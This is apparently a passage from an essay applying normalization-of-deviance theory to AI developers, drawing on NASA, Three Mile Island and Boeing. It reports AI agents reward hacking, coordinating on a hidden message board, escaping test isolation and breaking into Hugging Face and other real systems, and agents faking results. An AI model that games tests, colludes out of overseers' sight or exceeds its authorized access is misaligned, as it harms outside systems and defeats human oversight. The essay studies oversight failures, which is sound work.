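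No independent investigator has published a check of what the leaders knew. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged as an adviser, validated key findings. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. But as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains, they concentrated on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of what people at the company knew and did.

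Even if OpenAI is right about its leaders, that does not explain the advice of June 27. The responders that day had linked the suspicious activity to agents under test and found the message board, so they knew enough to see that the agents' isolation had failed. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, but there are at least three possibilities. Cheating in tests may have become so familiar that they considered it routine, which would be close to normalization. They may have recognized the behaviour as unusual but misjudged how far the agents could get. Or they may have thought that only someone more senior could stop an expensive test.

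There is some evidence of misjudgement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. But people can underestimate a danger because they have grown used to milder forms of it, so his statement is also consistent with normalization.

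According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Security analysts quoted in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the research firm IANS, focused more on the organization than on the models. The article pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance, and reported the analysts' view that OpenAI had not specified which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

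The Rogers Commission could question Mulloy and Russell under oath about why they had waived a constraint or closed a problem report. Investigators may obtain similar evidence from OpenAI. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve documents. Until the on-call staff's reasons are public, structural secrecy is the better explanation for the July 7 restart, and the June 27 advice remains the strongest sign that some staff had come to tolerate violations.

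### Was the break-in an outlier?

OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem for the whole field, present in all current leading language models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. But it describes the break-in as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. Both claims can be true, because a flaw can be common and still cause a disaster only in rare circumstances.

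These circumstances were not very rare in OpenAI's own tests, though. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and it admits that faulty tasks are difficult to avoid in large training runs. The last circumstance, communication between agents, returned within about a day of the restart.

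The number of agents also matters, because behaviour that is very rare in a single agent can be likely in a test of this size. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Suppose there were 20,000 agents, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86%. Copies of the same model are not really independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but one success was enough to open a channel for the rest.

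The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. In September, Fortune (2026) reported another case of OpenAI agents running their own message board, this time on a German wiki.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its past cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Because Anthropic found these cases in a later review, its apparently clean record before July was poor evidence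 that its tests were contained.

The Hugging Face attack was still unusual. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of agents attacking other systems without authorization. The accidental connection in Anthropic's tests was a simpler failure than hundreds of agents cooperating to get around their restrictions. "Outlier" therefore fairly describes the attack's scale and coordination, but not a model leaving a test and entering someone else's systems.

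Because the break-in happened in testing, it is evidence about OpenAI's standard for containing models whose flaws it is still trying to discover. It does not show that OpenAI had lowered its standard for releasing models to the public, since its products had protections that these tests lacked. In an evaluation OpenAI created afterwards, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Regulation may not cover models still in testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that Europe's reporting rules might not apply to the research model, which carried out most of the break-in.

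Google disclosed a similar problem in September 2026. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. The intrusions happened on separate occasions earlier in the year. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reported that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the websites it entered for part of the test. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributed the problem to a testing partner's misconfiguration, which is different from staff receiving a warning and setting it aside. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have now all reported that models under test entered real systems, so none of them could credibly call the next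 such escape unforeseeable.

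## Which conditions push a developer toward drift, and what has been tried against them?

Four developers have now reported that models under test entered real systems, so the cause is probably not peculiar to one company. Barkett and colleagues offer a shared explanation in a September 2026 paper, arguing that AI developers now work under the same four conditions that preceded the loss of Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. False assurance from past success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, which Vaughan described at NASA, keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Weakened independent oversight leaves nobody outside the organization in a position to object.

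### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues use Three Mile Island to illustrate structural secrecy. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the plant's second reactor stuck open, and the core partly melted. Engineers had made so many modifications that the reactor was hard to understand. Operators could not treat every minor anomaly as a crisis, so they handled them informally, and their workarounds became standard practice. On the day of the accident, contradictory instrument readings misled them about the reactor's state, and their training had not covered that combination of faults.

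The 737 MAX is their main example of weakened oversight. When Airbus announced a new competitor, the A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Certifying the MAX as a variant of the 737 also saved airlines the cost of simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data triggered this software on two flights, and the pilots could not override it. A congressional investigation found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification.

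The Boeing case fits Vaughan's theory better than Three Mile Island does. Boeing assessed each expansion of the software's authority and judged it acceptable, much as NASA did with each scorched O-ring. At Three Mile Island the workarounds were informal, so no one officially decided to accept them. That is closer to Rasmussen's picture of staff adapting to their workload. Perrow had used the same accident to argue that some disasters can happen without any loosening of standards, and Barkett and colleagues call their reading complementary to Perrow's.

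They also argue that AI developers are worse off than their predecessors because conditions that used to appear separately now appear together. This is hard to reconcile with their own statement that all four conditions enabled the pattern common to the three accidents. Vaughan also found production pressure and structural secrecy together at NASA. Their point about inexperience is stronger, since Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI developers are young companies whose products are harder to inspect than an aircraft.

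### Do these conditions predict disaster?

Barkett and colleagues chose accidents that investigators had documented unusually well. They concede that such cases show how the conditions operate but not how often they end in failure. This is a serious limit, because production pressure is so common that it would probably precede most disasters even if it contributed nothing. Suppose that 90 of 100 organizations running dangerous technology are under pressure, and that three of the 100, chosen at random, have a disaster. The chance that all three come from the 90 is about 73%. Finding out whether pressure raises the risk would require also studying organizations that did not fail. NASA's chart of damaged flights had the same gap, because it left out the flights without damage.

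Barkett and colleagues overstate their broader support when they cite a review of 33 works on high-risk industries as finding consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector. For that review, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". They found 147 works and kept those that applied the idea to safety in industries such as oil, aviation and healthcare. A search like this is bound to find normalization in every sector it covers. Roughly two thirds of the works relied on secondary data, and many of the rest were case studies. One researcher coded all the texts, and Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues describe the resulting model as preliminary and untested.

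The review is more useful as a summary of how specialists think the process works. In this account, someone departs from a procedure, nothing bad follows, and the risk starts to seem smaller, which makes the next departure easier. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures can all speed up this cycle, while a prompt response to a near miss can interrupt it.

The conditions that papers report vary by industry. Sedlar and colleagues found production pressure in 11 of 14 healthcare papers. They found a dulled sense of risk in only three of the healthcare papers, but in eight of nine papers on energy and process industries. Clinicians often said they had skipped a step to spare patients discomfort or because it was pointless. Staff at an AI developer who shorten a test so that users get a better model sooner could give a similar reason, and sometimes it would be a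 good one. The four conditions are therefore best used to decide where to look for drift, since finding one at a developer does not establish that its standards have slipped.

### Production pressure and the power to halt

The time a developer allows for testing would be the most direct measure of production pressure, but little public information is available. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety, while reports from 2025 describe much shorter reviews. Shorter reviews don't necessarily involve less testing, since developers can now automate many tests. But automated tests are designed to detect problems that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find the others.

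Departing employees have described the pressure from inside. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the two companies were not acting responsibly and were focused on beating each other. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested. He therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's technology, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing.

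Coxon's testimony is stronger evidence of pressure than of drift. He left over recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automatically improves its own capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His fear was about future systems, which a company could race to build without relaxing any standard for the models it sells today.

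Barkett and colleagues point to three employees who left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and Leike complained that "shiny products" took priority over safety. Barkett and colleagues read several such accounts as describing standards that eroded over a series of deployments in which nothing visibly went wrong. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned over safety concerns and conflicts of values soon after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. Robinson later described OpenAI staff as too rushed to consider big changes.

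Employees who think the standards are sound have little reason to say so publicly, so the number of people who resign in protest cannot show how common the problem is. Agreement between people who worked in different teams and years is stronger evidence, particularly if they can name a standard that changed. But commercial pressure does not always determine what developers release, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or restricted models in 2026 at some disadvantage to themselves.

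Barkett and colleagues propose a safety team that has the authority to stop a release and reports to people who are not responsible for the launch date. Managers who want to ship could not overrule it. At Thiokol, by contrast, four managers reversed their engineers' recommendation in a private meeting. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have this authority, because the chief executive can overrule it.

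OpenAI has tried something closer to the remedy in training. Its 30-minute rule for top-priority alarms puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A similar rule for the June 2026 tests might have changed the on-call staff's advice to let the run go on.

A team that answers only for preventing harm may also stop too much, since it gets no credit for the good a model does. A board could correct this by reviewing each halt after it has taken effect. Barkett and colleagues add an easier measure, requiring a written reply to every formal safety objection. In all three accidents they discuss, people had raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers had followed procedure in overruling them. A written reply would make the person overruling an engineer give a reason that others could check later, though it would not guarantee a better decision.

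### False assurance and staged release

According to Barkett and colleagues, each generation of models deployed without catastrophe raises the baseline of risk that people accept for the next. Older industries have had this problem for decades. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, observe that industries that measure safety by the absence of incidents are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents. A falling number of reported problems can also be misleading. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study that found far more anomaly reports from NASA's early shuttle missions than from the missions just before each of the two shuttle disasters. The researchers suspected that staff had stopped regarding many anomalies as worth reporting.

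AI developers test each new model rather than relying only on the previous model's record, and they sometimes let outsiders test it too. METR, for example, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The past intrusions that Anthropic discovered in its own cybersecurity tests show why a clean record is not enough.

One countermeasure is a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure. This makes people state the risks they have been tolerating without discussion. Another is staged release, where a developer gives a model to a few users first and then to more. Barkett and colleagues argue that whether the model advances by default matters more than the number of stages. If it advances unless someone proves it is dangerous, the developer has recreated the reversed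 burden of proof that Lund described at Thiokol. In their version of staged release, the model advances only with positive evidence of safety, and someone independent of the release team can stop it.

The two defaults can lead to different decisions from the same data. Suppose a developer will tolerate a certain harm in at most one conversation in 10,000. After 1,000 monitored conversations without that harm, a team that advances by default would have no reason to stop, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be 30 times the limit. A team that needed 95% confidence would have to keep the model at that stage until it had monitored about 30,000 conversations without the harm, assuming its monitoring caught every case.

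The evidence must also be able to show the danger. The user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured approval, so it could not. A developer also learns little from early stages about attackers, who may not be among the first users. OpenAI came closer to the ideal when it tried the long-horizon model on its own staff first, and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was another cautious first stage. Both companies made these choices case by case, so the examples don't commit either company to doing the same again.

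### Structural secrecy and blame-free reporting

The best example of structural secrecy at an AI developer is OpenAI's restart of testing in July 2026, if its leaders really did not know about the agents' message board. Barkett and colleagues argue more broadly that safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives, and that testers may document a problem without the authority to change the outcome.

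Deliberately withholding information from the public is a separate matter. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that people know about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on September 2 that it had not released the logs he had requested or addressed his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. A company may have good reasons to protect some logs, which can reveal security weaknesses or a customer's data, but those reasons are much weaker for a simple count of incidents.

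Developers have also shown signs of openness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a report published in May 2026. This was far more access than NASA's booster project gave anyone outside the shuttle program. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

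To help warnings spread within and between companies, Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes anonymous reports without assigning fault. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May could then have reported it without accusing a colleague or admitting a mistake. Analysts who received similar reports from several companies might have spotted the pattern before any of the companies did.

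Whether people would use such a system depends on its details. The studies in Sedlar and colleagues' review describe workers who kept quiet because they feared punishment or doubted that anything would change. In one hospital, the online reporting system was so awkward and slow that staff did not report recurrent problems and came to treat them as normal. AI incidents are also harder to report usefully, because a short description of what an agent did rarely explains why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper from GovAI, argues that current reporting relies mostly on public data and therefore omits records such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. These records are often the most revealing and the most private, so the system would need strict rules on who could read them.

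"No-fault" rules should protect an employee who reports a problem, but they should not excuse a company from compensating outsiders whom its agents have harmed.

### Independent oversight

Barkett and colleagues consider weakened oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four conditions in AI, since developers largely certify their own models, as Boeing did its aircraft. Developers also have most of the expertise needed to check a model. METR and UK AISI have shown that outsiders can acquire enough of it to find serious problems, but they have no right of access.

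The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in took six days and was much less thorough than what METR had proposed on July 28. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators would run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At the most demanding level, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

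Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted in Common Dreams, want a federal body to do this work, with the power to compel documents and testimony. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents and is independent of the FAA and the airlines. An investigator with subpoena power could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the June run continue. But the NTSB already existed when the FAA deferred to Boeing. Investigating accidents well does not stop a regulator from approving a dangerous design, so outside investigation complements checks before release but cannot replace them.

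Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed checks of that kind in a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but called for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies and the government able to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

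The waiting period is the only countermeasure here that acts directly on competition. A company that waits falls much less far behind if its rivals must wait too. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how quickly developers notice trouble. OpenAI's agents exchanged their first unauthorized message on May 12, and the company discovered on July 20, 69 days later, that its models had attacked Hugging Face. At that speed, a 60-day wait would have ended before the discovery, and a 90-day wait would have left three weeks to respond. This comparison is rough because Amodei's wait would begin at a different point and evaluators would be searching for problems during it.

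Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Established companies can benefit from rules that smaller ones struggle to afford to follow. The plan would reduce that problem if it applied only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend heavily on computing power. The evaluators' independence is the harder issue, because people who work inside a company for years may come to trust it as the FAA came to trust Boeing.

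Companies could also regulate themselves, which is faster than waiting for a law. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another and recommends that they follow the nuclear industry, which learned to regulate itself. Self-regulation works only while each company believes the others are complying, and developers have already written exceptions into their safety frameworks that apply if a rival does not comply.

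### What NASA's reforms did not fix

Such remedies can fail over time, as they did at NASA. In 1986 the Rogers Commission told the agency how it had gone wrong. NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster and preparing to fly again, moved management of the shuttle to headquarters and set up a safety office there. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up while re-entering the atmosphere, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing 81.9 seconds after launch.

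The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history of foam strikes that closely resembles that of the O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam debris, so the first strike violated the specification. Engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and each later strike seemed to confirm this. The shuttle's fragile heat-resistant tiles also needed constant replacement for other reasons, which NASA had budgeted for from the start, so managers easily came to see foam damage as another maintenance problem that lengthened the time between flights. Nobody tested what a large piece of foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

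In October 2002, a large piece of foam from a space shuttle's fuel tank hit one of the boosters. NASA had formally recorded earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but this time managers assigned only an "action". They set its deadline for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

One of the post-Challenger reforms helped make this possible. NASA had begun sorting problems into "in-family" ones, which fell within past experience, and "out-of-family" ones, which were new, so that engineers could concentrate on the new ones. NASA came to treat foam strikes as in-family, and their familiarity became a reason to pay them less attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the number of reforms had strengthened people's belief that the system was safe. Sedlar and colleagues report the same danger in other industries,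 where workers sometimes assume a new safeguard has solved the problem and feel free to take shortcuts.

Other reforms were incomplete or did not last. The Rogers Commission had wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but each space centre's safety staff still reported to that centre's director. Over the decade before the accident, the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut safety staff and handed more responsibility to contractors, and the Board found one person holding three safety jobs. Meanwhile, managers were trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station.

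After Columbia's launch, engineers who had seen video of the strike asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images without explaining how. The engineers therefore had to prove the danger without images that might have been their best evidence. A contractor estimated the damage using a model 400 times beyond its validated limits. Unlike in 1986, safety representatives attended the meetings, but they only listened and agreed. Including safety staff in meetings is evidently not enough if they depend on the program they are supposed to check.

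NASA still grounded the shuttle in these years, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that could obviously destroy the vehicle. Its standards drifted on the problem it had classed as minor. Similarly, OpenAI's pauses over hacking ability show that it takes a danger seriously once it has recognized it as severe, but they show much less about how it treats flaws it considers routine.

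The Board's use of Vaughan's theory is not independent support for it, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history. The downgraded classification and the postponed deadline are matters of record whether or not the theory is right.

### Does awareness protect AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of these risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. AI developers employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own models fail. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness cannot prevent drift while the structures that produce it remain, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. The Columbia accident partly supports their argument. NASA's staff knew in detail what had gone wrong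 with Challenger and still repeated many of the same mistakes, because they did not recognize the foam as the same kind of problem.

Some of the people building AI say openly that it may kill everyone, whereas Shuttle managers believed that foam and eroded O-rings were safe to fly with. These developers continue because they expect less careful rivals to do so if they stop. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right, and that the company was doing its best but had no plan for developing the most advanced models safely. Coxon and Amodei signed the same appeal for international action.

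Vaughan's theory explains how people stop seeing a danger, so it fits everyday flaws, such as models cheating in tests, better than the largest risks. People who knowingly go ahead despite a danger are gambling, even if their reasons are honourable. Blame-free reporting and pre-mortems would do little to change their minds, because they already know about the danger. A rule that also binds their competitors would remove the main reason they give for continuing.

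## Which signs distinguish learning from drift?

If competition pushes developers to relax their standards, the timing of their rule changes should give some sign of it. Barkett and colleagues use this idea as the basis for a test, which they call a "partial discriminator" between drift and honest learning. A developer that is learning should change its rules after new safety information, while one whose standards are drifting should change them after competitive events, such as a rival's release.

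Drift and learning should also change policies in different ways. Under drift, policy language becomes more permissive and exceptions for competitors' conduct become more entrenched. Under learning, developers qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds. Qualifications are an ambiguous sign, however, because they can also loosen a threshold. Anthropic's July 2026 change to its AI research threshold, for example, both qualified it and made it harder to reach.

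### Coding the revisions

To run the test, a researcher would split each new version of a framework into single changes. Coders who don't know the company or the date would label a change "looser" if it permits a release that the old text prohibited, "tighter" if it prohibits a release that the old text permitted, and "mixed" if it does both. Someone else, without seeing the labels, would compile dated lists of safety evidence and competitive events. The researcher could then count how often each kind of change followed each kind of event within a fixed period, such as 60 days.

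Fifteen changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made between October 2024 and July 2026 allow a rough test. Nine were looser, four tighter and two mixed. Four of the nine looser changes followed a relevant move by a competitor, as did two of the four tighter ones, so the timing does not link loosening to competition. Developers cited competitors' conduct for three of the looser changes and none of the tighter ones. This is only weak evidence of a link, because if three of these 13 changes were picked at random, all three would be looser ones about 29% of the time. The sample is too small to settle the question, and nobody has coded the changes blind.

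A larger sample would still have problems. If rivals release important models at random, once a month on average, the chance that at least one falls in the 60 days before any given date is 1 − e^−2, or about 86%. Most revisions would then follow a rival's release within 60 days even if the two were unrelated, so researchers would have to compare the revisions with randomly chosen dates. Publication dates can also be misleading, because a developer may have decided on a revision months earlier, as OpenAI had with its April 2025 framework.

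The hardest events to interpret are both a competitor's success and new information about safety. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a competitor's success, and it also mattered for safety because anyone could download a capable model whose safeguards users could remove. Researchers cannot tell from the timing of a rule change which of the two a developer responded to, but they sometimes can from its direction. Evidence that a danger is greater than expected is a reason to tighten a rule, so if a developer loosens the rule and cites its rivals, learning about the danger is a poor explanation for the change. Researchers could also study events of only one kind, such as a rival's fundraising or an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

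A test that looks only for competitive events has a more basic problem, which is that it would have missed the change in NASA's O-ring standard. NASA had no competitor flying shuttles, and its standard changed after flights that returned safely. The researcher therefore needs a third list, of releases that ended without disaster. Barkett and colleagues also suggest adding former employees' testimony to the same timeline, which could help if an employee remembers colleagues citing an uneventful release as the reason for relaxing a rule.

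Seven further signs concern how a developer treats a particular flaw. They come from the shuttle investigations, which described most of them as failures at NASA. Applying them to AI developers is an inference, and it is weaker for some signs than for others.

### Release criteria and the burden of proof

A release criterion is much less useful if the developer wrote it after seeing the test result. Feynman observed that the criteria in NASA's readiness reviews often developed a "gradually decreasing strictness". When engineering could not keep up with the launch schedule, people found apparently logical arguments for altering once-conservative criteria. Outsiders can compare the date of a developer's framework or test plan with the date of the results. The criterion should predate the first appearance of the flaw, not just the latest test. Thiokol's engineers calculated their limit of 0.090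 inches before the worst erosion of 1985, but only after rings had begun to burn.

Where nobody wrote a criterion, asking reviewers what they would have accepted earlier can partly replace it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that debris damaged Columbia's tiles on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known this in advance. An interviewer could ask an AI developer's reviewers whether they would have approved a release if they had seen its test results a year earlier. If they say no, their tolerance has changed, though perhaps for a good reason.

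A criterion set before testing can still mislead if it is so lax that every model passes. A developer can also keep the criterion but make the test easier. Changing a criterion after seeing the result is legitimate if the test turns out to be faulty, but the developer should publish the outcome under both the old and new criteria.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. During Columbia's last flight, the burden fell on the engineers who feared damage. Barkett and colleagues call this reversal the defining symptom of normalization at NASA.

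Between 1988 and 2003, NASA's default response to a debris strike shifted away from inspecting the damage. In December 1988, on the second flight after the Challenger disaster, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, and Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. In 2003, managers declined to seek pictures of Columbia's wing. Columbia carried no robotic arm on that flight, but NASA could have asked the Defense Department for images.

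The best public evidence of whether an AI developer is learning or drifting is what its procedures require when time runs out. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms, for example, requires a stop when there is uncertainty. But written procedures can mislead. NASA's always required contractors to prove that they were ready to fly, yet on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that they were not. The burden of proof must also be possible to meet. Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every use, but a developer can gather evidence for a specific claim, such as that agents cannot reach the internet from a particular sandbox.

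### Causes and tolerances

A developer that has learned about a flaw should be able to explain why it occurs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote of NASA's engineers that they "understood what was happening, but they never understood why". In October 2002, three weeks after a large piece of foam broke off a fuel tank, NASA's case for the next flight was mostly that nothing terrible had happened. NASA noted in a chart that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the chance of losing more was no higher or lower than before, which the Board pointed out meant it was just as high.

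NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off that spot. The calculation left out some known losses and didn't account for flights without usable pictures. After the accident, the Board found foam loss there on seven of the 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%.

Outsiders reading a developer's account of an incident can look for an explanation that predicts when the flaw will return, ideally supported by an experiment in which removing the cause removes the flaw. OpenAI had no such explanation when it restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. By late August, after the break-in, it had made real progress, identifying four patterns behind its agents' behaviour, including cheating and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

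A wrong explanation can still reassure people. NASA thought that trapped gas was pushing foam off the shuttle's external tank and made small vent holes to release it, but later experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be responsible. Understanding a cause also doesn't remove it. OpenAI's models still hallucinate, even though the company has a good statistical account of why.

Tolerance for a flaw should also decrease as models become more capable and more people use them, since total harm can rise even when the failure rate falls. The accident literature supports this sign only indirectly, because the shuttle did not become more powerful from one flight to the next. The nearest precedent is the Challenger inquiry's finding, cited by Vaughan, that NASA had reduced its safety workforce even as it flew more often.

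OpenAI described a similar mismatch after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. People were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had the year before, but this use had not been a primary focus of OpenAI's safety work. The company's rules since the Hugging Face break-in, however, are stricter for more capable models. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools. For models like Astra, it also requires this monitoring in every other use with tools.

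Outsiders can look for such steps in frameworks and compare them with published user numbers. They usually can't calculate the total harm, because developers rarely publish how often people use a model for something dangerous or delicate. A falling failure rate may also mean the model has become better at recognizing tests.

### Waivers and recurring flaws

A waiver that never ends is a warning sign of drift, though a temporary one can be a sensible response to a requirement that a developer cannot meet yet. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, when Columbia was lost, NASA was tracking 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that most of the waivers in force in 2003 had existed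 since a purge prompted by the Challenger accident.

Hale (2005), in *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale*, set out a better procedure for waivers when he was the shuttle's deputy program manager. He first asked whether NASA could make the part comply. If it could not, he wanted technical evidence that the part was safe for at least a limited time, and he did not accept inconvenience or the schedule as sufficient reasons. He asked whether the requirement itself was out of date only after those steps. He wrote that NASA had granted too many earlier waivers for the life of the program, "with no plan to return to the requirement".

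An expiry date is useful only if the review that follows can end in a refusal. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that the Board proposed recertifying the entire shuttle in 2010 if NASA wanted to fly it until 2020 or beyond. The Board's chairman said the shuttle might not pass.

AI developers rarely speak of waivers, but outsiders can find equivalents in the exceptions to their frameworks and in their admissions of non-compliance. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards when rivals are careless. This exception has several conditions, but none sets a date by which the original safeguards must return.

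The number of waivers is a poor guide to risk. Hale's office reduced NASA's active waivers from over 5,000 to fewer than 500, partly by deleting duplicates and several hundred that applied to parts the shuttle no longer carried. Hale argued that NASA had more waivers than other organizations because its requirements were stricter. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* cites waivers as an example of apparent violations that Vaughan found NASA's rules allowed. A developer can also avoid waivers by rewriting the requirement, as Anthropic did when it doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline.

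Some flaws persist without a formal waiver, appearing in report after report with no deadline for a fix. To prevent this, NASA required that any "in-flight anomaly" be resolved, or shown to pose no threat, before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identifies a March 1992 flight as the first to launch with a foam anomaly from the previous mission still open. Ten years later, managers gave a major foam loss a lesser label, so the rule no longer applied. NASA's problem database included only strikes labeled as in-flight anomalies, which hid the full trend.

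A reader can follow a flaw in the same way through a developer's successive system cards, noting how often it appears, what the developer calls it and whether anyone has promised a date for a fix. Applying this sign to system cards as well as flight reviews is an inference, and it could penalize developers for being open. Five of the seven known foam losses from that spot occurred on Columbia, so the Board first suspected that NASA had overlooked a trend. It then noticed that cameras had photographed the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. Likewise, the developer that tests its models most thoroughly may report the most recurring flaws.

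Developers can't set a deadline for fixing some flaws. Nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, for example, so a promise to do so by next spring would not be credible. But a developer could commit to a date by which its agents can no longer take irreversible actions after reading untrusted text.

### Dissent

Healthy organizations record objections, answer them and let some of them stop a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how an objection can disappear without anyone suppressing it. The engineers studying the foam strike had become so demoralized that their presentation didn't mention their need for better pictures. A manager then summarized the presentation aloud and left out the engineers' uncertainties. The Board also concluded that requiring everyone responsible to sign at NASA's readiness reviews made no one accountable.

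Barkett and colleagues propose requiring a written answer to dissent as a remedy. Outsiders usually learn about dissent only from resignations, testimony or leaked documents. A system card could instead record that some reviewers opposed the release and explain why the developer went ahead.

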